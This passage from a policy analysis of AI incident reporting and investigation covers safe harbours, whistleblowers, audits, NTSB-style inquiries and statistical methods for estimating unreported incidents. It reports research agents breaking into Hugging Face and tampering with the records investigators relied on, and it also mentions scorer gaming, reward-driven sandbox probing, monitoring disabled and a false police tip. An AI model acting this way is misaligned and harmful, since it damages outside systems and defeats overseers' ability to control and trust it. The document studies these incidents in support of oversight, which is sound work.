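If an agent steals a person's medical records, that person gains nothing from the developer reporting the theft on time. A safe harbour also weakens developers' incentive to prevent incidents, because it reduces the threat of fines and damages. Suppose a $3 million safeguard would have prevented the intrusion in the example. Without a safe harbour, the intrusion costs the developer at least $4.2 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. If a generous safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $1 million, the developer would save money by skipping the safeguard and reporting the intrusion on time.

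This is a good argument against full immunity but a weaker one against a modest safe harbour. If protection saved the company $1 million, reporting would cost $4 million, less than concealment at $4.2 million but more than the safeguard at $3 million. The developer would then have reason to prevent the intrusion, and to report it if prevention failed.

Legislators can also attach conditions, much as the FAA does. A developer might qualify only if it:

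- reported within the deadline and told the victims;
- preserved the logs and gave investigators full access to them;
- had not acted deliberately or recklessly;
- had not suffered an earlier incident from the same unrepaired fault; and
- fixed the fault by an agreed date.

The protection could reduce the regulator's fines but leave victims free to sue. This would make it less attractive to developers, since many of them fear lawsuits most, but shielding them from lawsuits too would encourage candour at the victims' expense.

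Under such a rule, if OpenAI had reported within ten days of the 27 June alert, it would have avoided a fine for what the agents had done up to then. But it would have had no automatic protection for the July attack. A regulator would have asked whether restarting the cyber evaluations on 7 July was reckless, given what the company had just learned.

But in that case, the June report would have become evidence that OpenAI had received a warning. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what engineers knew and when, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A developer's lawyers would foresee this and advise the company to write less.

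A 2005 American law partly solves this problem in medicine. Hospitals can send their analyses of medical errors to specialised safety organisations, and a patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain those analyses for a lawsuit. The lawyer can still get the patient's medical records and question the staff. A similar law for AI would protect an engineer's explanation of why the run had seemed safe to continue, but not the alert, the logs or the decision itself, which a court could still use to establish negligence. However, hospitals have tried to claim the protection for ordinary records, and courts have spent years deciding which documents qualify.

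A state can only partly promise developers that their reports won't be used against them. California could waive its own fines, but it could not stop Alabama's attorney general from using a report in his own case. Congress could bind every state, which is one reason for developers to prefer a federal law.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

Companies conceal less when their own employees can report them. A developer that hides an incident needs everyone who saw the alert to stay silent, including people who later leave for a competitor. After the Hugging Face breach, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking it to protect employees from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

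In California, SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and brief senior officers every quarter. The act does not protect most other staff, and someone at an outside testing company such as Irregular may be the first to see an agent reach a real system. Because the protection depends on catastrophic risk, an engineer who wanted to reveal the visa applications might not have qualified either.

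Legislators could extend the protection to contractors and to reports of any control incident, and could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial misconduct between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. Such payments make concealment much riskier, but they may also tempt an employee to wait until a small problem grows and would earn a larger reward. Reducing the reward for late reports would help.

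Unlike whistleblowers, auditors can look for incidents that nobody at the company has noticed, but they are unlikely to find a rare one by checking test runs at random. Suppose a developer has made 100,000 test runs in a year and one of them contains an unreported intrusion. An auditor who reads 1,000 runs chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. In the earlier example, that raises the overall chance of discovery only from 20 to 20.8 per cent, so concealment is still cheaper. If the auditor instead picks 1,000 at random from the 2,000 runs that raised an alert or contacted an unapproved address, and the intrusion is among those 2,000, the chance of finding it is 50 per cent. That raises the overall chance of discovery to 60 per cent and the expected cost of concealment to $12.6 million.

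That calculation depends on the auditor being able to see every alert and outgoing connection, and being willing to report what it finds. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to HeadTopics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants* (2026), an automated news summary. The summary describes these steps as compulsory, although the accord is voluntary. An auditor that depends on the developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Newsom's plan for California includes checks on whether auditors assess risks accurately or perform what the Los Angeles Times calls "regulatory theater".

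A regulator could choose the auditor and have the developer pay for the audit through a common fund. It could also test the auditor by asking the developer's security team to plant harmless fake intrusions in the logs without telling the auditor where they are. An auditor that missed several of these would probably miss a real one. If the auditor found a real incident that staff had recognised but not reported, the developer should lose its safe harbour for that incident and face the full fine.

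## Investigating a serious incident

An auditor who finds an unreported intrusion knows that it happened but rarely why. The developer can offer an explanation in its report, but it chooses which facts go in. Investigators test that explanation against evidence the developer did not select, so they need the power to copy records, question staff and rerun the model. Someone other than the developer has to decide when the investigation opens and closes. The investigation should end with recommendations to named organisations that can prevent a repeat.

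### How the NTSB works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the country and the more serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 because the department's own rules or inspectors could have contributed to an accident under investigation. The NTSB cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or write a regulation.

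On 5 January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The investigation went through these stages:

1. The NTSB opened the case itself, without waiting for a request, and sent a team under an investigator-in-charge.
2. The investigator-in-charge named the "parties", organisations whose products or staff were involved and whose experts could help. They included Boeing and Alaska Airlines. The aviation regulator, the FAA, takes part by law.
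3. Working groups collected facts. An NTSB specialist led each group, and experts from the parties worked in it.
4. After a month, the NTSB published a preliminary report. Marks on the aircraft showed that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing before it moved.
5. In August 2024, witnesses testified at a public hearing.
6. NTSB staff analysed the evidence without the parties, who could submit their own proposed conclusions.
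7. In June 2025, the board's members voted in public on the probable cause and the recommendations.

Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets. Someone closed it without the bolts, and nobody had created the record that would have prompted an inspection. The board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight for this kind of work. Disciplining whoever left out the bolts would have done little to prevent the same failure on another aircraft. The board also criticised the FAA's inspections.

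NTSB rules describe an investigation as fact-finding that has no opposing sides and does not decide anyone's legal liability. Parties may not send lawyers or people who represent insurers or claimants. Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Courts generally apply this to the board's conclusions, not its investigators' factual records, so a passenger suing Boeing could show a jury the measurements but not the board's finding of probable cause. NTSB staff may testify about facts but not give opinions. The bar does not apply to criminal trials.

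The NTSB gives each recommendation a number, a recipient and a public status, such as "Open, Acceptable Response" or "Closed, Unacceptable Action". The transportation secretary must respond within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Other recipients don't have to respond, and no recipient has to carry out a recommendation. By the NTSB's count, recipients have carried out about four in five, though some took a very long time. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began to call for systems that stop trains automatically. Congress required them in 2008, after 25 people died in a crash in California, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

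A well-known weakness of the party system is that the manufacturer, which usually understands the aircraft best, may also have the most to lose, while injured passengers and bereaved families have no experts taking part in the investigation. Researchers at RAND, whom the NTSB had asked to examine the system, warned in 1999 that the sums at stake in lawsuits gave parties a strong motive to steer an investigation, and advised the board to use more outside experts. Two months after the Alaska Airlines accident, the NTSB's chair told senators that Boeing still had not named the 25 people on the team that handled doors. Boeing supplied the names soon afterwards, but its security cameras had recorded over the footage of the work. When Boeing gave reporters unpublished details that June, the NTSB cut off its access to the investigation's information. The NTSB could do this without losing access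 to evidence because it can subpoena what it needs.

### OpenAI investigates itself

No comparable body exists for AI, so the inquiries into the Hugging Face breach were voluntary. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page joint analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

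OpenAI had access to every record it had kept, and it published its findings 37 days after finding that its agents were linked to the breach. Its staff reconstructed the agents' actions from logs, then searched the reasoning in millions of earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check key findings. OpenAI says it retained CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that companies often use to keep advisers' work out of court.

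OpenAI's main finding was that tasks the agents could not solve had driven much of the behaviour. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

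OpenAI traced part of the cause to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it but could not set the time through the website. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and earned a reward. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent during training, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, became much more common.

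The report contains much less about the people involved. OpenAI records that on-call staff advised on 27 June letting the run continue, but it does not explain why, or who approved the restart on 7 July and on what grounds. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and says a separate review of its processes is continuing. An NTSB report would be similarly incomplete if it recorded the missing bolts but left Boeing to review its own factory procedures.

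### What METR and Redwood could examine

METR and Redwood wrote a joint report, so theirs was a single outside inquiry. Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The inquiry also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the security damage.

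The original plan allowed two days. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board, and the full copy arrived late on the last day. They told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back twice:

| Visit | Evidence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; full message board at the end | Partial draft without firm conclusions |
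| 5 to 6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | They traced messages to agents and found that most of the activity was missing |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of them already seen | They discovered the faked commands and reconstructed the agents' large joint projects |

OpenAI later calculated that the first 285 transcripts contained about 30 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, its readers would not have learned that agents had tampered with the records it relied on.

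The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for particular behaviours, such as deceiving people, and then checked selected passages by hand. They found that the research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. Of 533 agents using the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were labelled as seeking information about the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts, but the investigators had no time to check these labels closely. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

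The two reports disagree about the agents' motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while OpenAI still wrote on the same day that they had looked for solutions online. The investigators' figures suggest that many agents wanted both, so the disagreement may be partly about emphasis.

The reports also differ on how many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues give 30 to 40 per cent, which is at least 269 of the 898 tasks. If models correctly answered all but 198, at least 71 of the "impossible" tasks had correct answers. Perhaps models obtained those flags without using the intended flaw, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how they obtained them. One of the estimates could also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues could not resolve the difference because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI had reviewed drafts of their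 report, but its own does not address the difference.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and suggested changes to emphasis and tone. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI gave them free use of its models but no other payment. They also admit that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of their decisions about the text. This influence is a good reason not to make such access depend on developers' invitations. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted the law to require NTSB-style access if companies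 would not grant both that access and editorial independence.

### From what happened to why

Root-cause analysis is a structured search for the causes behind an event's immediate trigger. Aviation investigators often use HFACS, which Ezell and colleagues describe as having four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, supervision, and the organisation. An investigator works back from the act and asks at each level what allowed the problem below it. HFACS has no obvious place for model training. Ezell and colleagues' own framework covers training but not managers' decisions, so someone investigating an AI incident needs parts of both frameworks.

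| Level | Possible cause of the Hugging Face breach | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | Agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts | Replay the task after telling agents how it scores them |
| Conditions | Impossible tasks and a shared package store | Replay with solvable tasks, then with separate stores |
| Training | Rewards for getting round obstacles | Compare copies of the model saved before and after those rewards |
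| Supervision | Staff let the run continue on 27 June | Interview them and see how they handled similar alerts |
| Organisation | Nobody had clear authority to stop a run | Ask who believed they could, and check past cases |

The tests matter because it is easy to write a plausible explanation after an incident. OpenAI's 93 per cent figure is strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed, but agents may also work longer on such tasks, and agents that work longer find the board more often. To separate the effect of impossibility from that of working time, an investigator could give some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, with the same time limit, and count how many in each group left the exercise.

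In one experiment of this kind, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial products could cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99 per cent. OpenAI calls the result preliminary and does not name the model it tested. If the result holds for the research model, the lack of those instructions and software in the test setup was also a cause of the incident. The outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had closed off access to that model.

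Investigators also need to know why a model misbehaved to judge how extensive the remedy must be. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this work "model forensics" and argues that a bad action alone does not prove bad intent. A simple text filter may be enough to stop a model that broke a rule by mistake, but a model that deliberately subverts the rule will get around the filter. In the Hugging Face case, many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on, so a clearer instruction alone would probably not have stopped them.

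### Making investigation compulsory

GovAI recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and points out that Europe's rules do not. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has proposed that government first coordinate the response to a major incident and then investigate its root causes, so that other sectors can learn from them. Ortega's national security scheme would also let the investigating agency impose new security rules, a power the NTSB has always lacked.

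GovAI would also make developers plan their repairs and have someone follow up. OpenAI's report shows why this is necessary. Its "Changes made" section lists several tools that were still in development, including one to halt every run of a given type at once. On an NTSB-style public list, that item would stay open until someone outside OpenAI had seen the tool work. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An inspector could easily test this rule by planting a fake alert and timing the response.

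The nearest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 and modelled loosely on the NTSB. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, but its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service severely criticised Microsoft and found that the company had left an inaccurate statement about the cause uncorrected for months. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were examining another Chinese hacking campaign. An AI board would need a statute that gave it subpoena power and protected its members from dismissal. Even that might not be enough, since President Trump also removed a member of the NTSB in 2025.

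Such a board could not investigate everything. If a full investigation took five people three months, investigating the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California would take 100 person-years. The board could instead fully investigate every incident in which an agent entered an outsider's system or disabled its developer's monitoring, along with a few near misses each year, and ask for short written explanations of the rest.

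### Four objections

Few people can do this work, and most of them work for developers. The NTSB has the same difficulty with jet engines, which is why it makes companies parties to its investigations. An AI board could name the developer, the victim and the makers of the affected software as parties. In the Hugging Face case, JFrog's engineers would have understood the flaws in Artifactory better than any official. The board would still need enough specialists of its own to notice when a party was steering the investigation. It could bring in academics and former developer staff for single cases if they declared their financial interests.

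Dependence on the developer's tools is harder to avoid. At 250 words a minute, and with three words to every four tokens, a person would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of 5 million tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 160 years of full-time work. Investigators therefore have to use AI, and Wijk and colleagues had to use a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also needed OpenAI to switch off safety filters that interfered with their analysis and to raise their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

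A board could reduce this dependence by running a different company's model on the board's own machines. It could also test the model by hiding invented incidents in the transcripts and counting how many the model finds. If the model found 45 out of 50, the board could roughly estimate the share of real incidents the model misses, at least for incidents like the invented ones.

Thorough investigations are also slow. The Alaska Airlines case took more than 17 months, and developers replace their models much faster. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry into an AI incident could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In the Alaska Airlines case, the FAA grounded similar aircraft the day after the panel blew out, and the public knew about the bolts within a month. An AI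 regulator could likewise suspend one type of test within a day while the board continued its work. Late findings about supervision and training would still be useful, because a developer may keep the same managers and training methods through several generations of models.

The most serious objection is that safety investigations could conflict with court cases, because California is already suing OpenAI. An engineer who speaks openly to safety investigators may then have to answer questions from the state's lawyers. Congress could copy the rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of suits for damages, but would have to word it more broadly because California wants penalties and court orders. Victims should keep access to the underlying facts, as they do after an air crash.

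The NTSB's investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, but the FBI takes over if the attorney general finds signs that someone caused the accident by an intentional criminal act. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so deliberately, though no person had told them to. A law for AI should say that only a human's intent transfers the case. Otherwise, the board would have to hand over every investigation of an agent that hacked something. The law should also cover state prosecutors, because the NTSB's priority does not bind them.

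### Judging an investigation

Readers can usually find out from an investigation's methods section and footnotes whether it was independent and complete. The most useful questions are these, with answers for the three investigations above:

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | NTSB on the Boeing panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions? | OpenAI | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | NTSB |
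| Could the investigators demand evidence? | Yes, from their own company | No, they could only ask | Yes, by subpoena |
| Did they estimate or identify what was missing? | No estimate of missing activity | Yes, a little under 10 per cent of board activity | Yes, the removal record and the video |
| Who could cut the text? | OpenAI | OpenAI, for non-public information | NTSB, within laws on trade secrets |
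| Did they explain staff decisions? | No | No, out of scope | Yes |
| Who checks the repairs? | OpenAI's own committees | Nobody, out of scope | NTSB, in public |

An independent account of an incident can be less complete than the developer's own. OpenAI examined training, which the outsiders could not, so its report covers more of the causes. But readers have to take OpenAI's word for them, which makes the outsiders' account easier to trust. Each account is most credible where it goes against the interests of the people who wrote it, as when OpenAI admits that training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

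It also helps to ask whether new evidence was still changing the conclusions when the investigators stopped. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their account after each return visit. They also ran 12 searches for particular behaviours across the full set of transcripts, but had no time to use much of what three of those searches found.

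## Finding patterns across many reports

An investigation can establish why one test went wrong, but not whether the same fault is causing incidents at other companies. Suppose a flaw in a widely used web tool lets agents out of their sandboxes about once per million hours of work, and five developers each run agents for 400,000 hours a year. If the escapes are independent, any one developer has a 6 per cent chance of seeing two or more in a year, and will probably treat a single escape as a fluke. A custodian with all five developers' reports has a 59 per cent chance of seeing at least two, and can notice that the agents were using the same tool.

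Pooled reports can also show that a fault lies outside the company that reports it. Irregular's faulty test environment affected several developers, each of which could reasonably have blamed its own model. Someone reading all the reports would have seen Irregular's name in each.

### Counts and rates

OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Anthropic found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. These counts can't be used to compare how often the companies' agents misbehave, because the companies were counting different things. A count also means little without a denominator, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. Anthropic reported checking more than 141,000 test runs, which works out to about two cases per 100,000 runs.

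A convenient denominator for AI agents' incident rates is the agent-hour, which is one agent working for one hour. A developer that reports 40 incidents in 10 million agent-hours has a rate of 4 per million. One that reports 10 incidents in 1 million agent-hours has a rate of 10 per million, although its count is much lower. An hour in a hacking test gives an agent more chances to break into something than an hour of summarising documents, so a regulator would want the hours split by type of task and by what the agents were allowed to do.

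Developers hold these figures, and outsiders see few of them. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers often have to reconstruct how people use AI models from surveys and voluntary disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some general usage statistics, but a regulator interested in control incidents would also need to know how many hours agents spend in training and testing.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count of reported incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely people are to report the harm. If any one of these doubles, the count doubles too.

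Researchers tried to separate growth in use from changes in harm per conversation among American chatbot users who seek support about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, the estimates were 12 million and 4 million. Bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but fell from 60 to 33 per cent of conversations. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59 per cent probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 per cent probability that harm per conversation was getting worse. They considered the remaining 31 per cent too close to call.

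The estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's published figures for how well ChatGPT handled difficult conversations about suicide, which the researchers applied to every chatbot and every conversation of this type. The fall from 60 to 33 per cent is therefore based on OpenAI's reports of its own progress and assumes that its competitors' chatbots improved by the same amount. The absolute numbers may also be too high, since chatbots probably do better in easier conversations.

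### Checking press reports against an official record

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test whether public incident databases track what happens. Companies that test these cars on California's roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on the press and contained 75 self-driving car incidents from between July 2014 and February 2025.

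The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, modelled on those of an epidemic:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion
- endemic and unmitigated
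- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

The press data and the official data gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The stated length of the comparison is 85 months, but the paper's dates span only 74, so the exact figures need checking. Agreement between the two datasets is so low that a small correction would probably not change the conclusion.

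Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues infer that the incidents are due to more driving rather than worse driving. That is plausible, but the decline was not statistically significant. If the true rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong would appear about 27 per cent of the time.

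Abraham and colleagues conclude that software cannot determine the phase from press data alone, and that experts should determine it using the data as one input. As an illustration, they read the database's reports and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit after an accident in 2023. The written reports clearly contain information that monthly counts lose. The exercise is weaker evidence that an expert panel would identify the phase correctly, because the researchers read the reports themselves and also had the official record.

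Deepfakes, their other case, have no official record. The researchers analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025. They estimated usage from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used Google searches to adjust for media attention. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. But GitHub popularity measures programmers' interest better than it measures attempted fraud. The final label also depended partly on the researchers' judgement. The six-phase rules classed the later period as "endemic mitigated", but the researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the underlying risk.

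Journalists want such verdicts whether or not the data can support them. The AI Incident Database published an informal blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale.

### Estimating what nobody reported

A denominator does not correct for incidents that are never recorded. If two sources independently cover the same period, the overlap between them gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed.

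In an invented example, developers report 40 control incidents to a regulator, and victims report 30 to a separate programme. Analysts find 12 incidents in both sets of reports.

1. Developers reported 12 of the victims' 30 incidents, or 40 per cent.
2. If developers reported 40 per cent of all incidents, then their 40 reports are 40 per cent of the total.
3. The total is therefore about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The usual formula gives the same answer: 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.
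4. The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 are missing from both.

With so few matches, the estimate is imprecise. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the 95 per cent range is roughly 65 to 130.

The main assumption is that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. In practice, spectacular break-ins tend to reach both lists and quiet ones neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If victims report only when the developer has stayed silent, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

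Analysts also have to match the reports correctly. If they fail to recognise four of the 12 shared incidents, perhaps because one list gives the date of the event and the other the date of its discovery, the estimate rises to 40 × 30 ÷ 8 = 150. False reports also raise the estimate, as does using lists that define an incident differently. Comparing the lists cannot count incidents that neither source could have recorded, such as an escape that the developer's monitor missed and that affected nobody else.

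Epidemiologists have long used capture-recapture. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods* cites studies that used it to estimate how many patients a cancer registry had missed and how many people in Portugal had tuberculosis.

*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts capture-recapture to error-prone diagnoses, and AI incident reports will also be error-prone. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies capture-recapture to more than two reporting systems.

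*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collected 602 candidate reports about AI agents from 17 channels and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. It does not use the duplicates to estimate the total number of incidents, including those missing from the registry, because the channels overlap and were not sampled at random.

A random audit largely avoids the problem, though the auditor may still fail to recognise some incidents. Suppose an auditor picks test runs at random and finds 30 incidents, of which the developer had reported 12. The developer's reporting rate is then about 40 per cent, and its choices about what to report cannot have influenced which runs the auditor picked.

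### How much medicine misses

Researchers in medicine have measured under-reporting in this way for decades, by finding cases independently and checking how many somebody had reported.

| Cases | How many researchers checked | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse drug reactions | 43 estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries | Median 94% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction (Canada) | 674 episodes over six years | 96% |
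| Severe skin reactions to drugs (one Australian centre) | 81 patients | 28% |
| Severe allergic reactions to drugs (Australia) | 80 patients | 53% |
| Harm to hospital patients (United States) | 266 events at 154 hospitals | 49%, with another 16% unclear |

The first row comes from a review by Hazell and Shakir. According to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the middle half of the review's estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent, and the median was still 85 per cent for particular serious reactions to particular drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives the Canadian and Australian figures. The Australian figures show that reporting can be much better than the median, at least for severe reactions.

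In the American study, inspectors at the US health department identified harm among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, and later asked the hospitals whether their internal systems had captured it. The study therefore did not depend on doctors volunteering reports to an outside body. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that in 46 per cent of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspectors' own summary, attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions.

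HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had captured 94 of the events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside authority, but they reported only five. Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate, but the result suggests that a mandate may not produce complete data.

A regulator can't use any of these percentages to work out how many AI incidents are missing. A doctor who sees a rash may not know that a drug caused it, while a developer may have a full transcript of what its agent did. But the developer would be reporting on its own product, and doctors don't usually work for the company that made the drug.

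Reporting systems have revealed dangers even when they received only some of the cases. In 1998 American doctors began giving infants RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel. Eleven of those cases occurred within a week of vaccination. Officials calculated that, given the number of doses, chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in that week. Although the count was lower than expected, officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so they recommended suspending the vaccine's use while they investigated. Studies then confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

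### A warning from proportions

Drug regulators often have thousands of reports and no reliable figure for how many people took each drug. They can still ask whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. AI analysts could do the same for a model. In this invented example, some reports describe agents disabling the software that monitors them:

| | Disabled monitoring | Other incidents | All reports |
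|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| All other models | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Disabled monitoring accounts for 12 ÷ 60 = 20 per cent of the reports about Model X and 10 ÷ 200 = 5 per cent of the reports about other models. The proportional reporting ratio is 20 ÷ 5 = 4. Drug safety analysts commonly look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. This example meets all three criteria.

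The ratio does not mean that Model X disables monitoring four times as often as the other models. Suppose Model X worked for 10 million agent-hours and the other models combined worked for the same number. The reported rates would then be 1.2 per million hours for Model X and 1.0 for the others, which are almost the same. The ratio is high mainly because Model X has few reports of anything else.

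The ratio can even rise because a model has become safer. If Model X's developer fixed an unrelated fault and the other incidents fell from 48 to 18, disabled monitoring would make up 12 of 30 reports, or 40 per cent. The ratio would double to 8, though agents were disabling monitoring as often as before. Publicity can also raise the ratio, if a news story about Model X prompts its users to look for that one behaviour.

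Analysts can therefore use a high ratio to decide where to look next. They should read the 12 reports, remove any duplicates, and check whether Model X does different work or has a better monitor. Then they can give several models the same tasks and count the incidents. The FDA did much the same when it compared bleeding rates for dabigatran and warfarin.

### What AI databases over-represent

Mengesha and colleagues say that databases built from news stories over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widespread harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that these databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world.

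One event can also produce many entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for chatbots and self-harm in the United States and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The registry of agent incidents by Kumar and colleagues has a different bias, because security researchers supply much of it. Somebody suffered actual harm in 38 per cent of its 487 records. That figure mostly reflects where the records came from:

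| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the maker | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published another 200 demonstrations, the share of records involving actual harm would fall even though agents would be no safer. One research website also supplies so many records that excluding them raises the share from 24 to 31 per cent among cases in which a generative AI agent acted.

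The same bias could mislead someone comparing types of agent. In that group, harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records about simple assistants and 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents. But the records about assistants are mostly vulnerabilities and demonstrations, while many of those about autonomous agents are real-world failures. When the researchers used the full registry and gave each type the same mix of sources, the figures were 42 and 45 per cent. Some groups are too small for this comparison to settle whether autonomy matters. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, though their warnings against reading the registry as a measure of risk do little to promote those products.

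### One event, several labels

Analysts can pool reports only if people file similar events under the same heading. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing definitions, classification schemes, monitoring practices and reporting forms, and finds inconsistencies at every stage. It describes the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap, and proposes guidelines and a reporting template as starting points.

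Some of the classification schemes they compare sort incidents by cause and others by harm. The false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police shows how much this matters:

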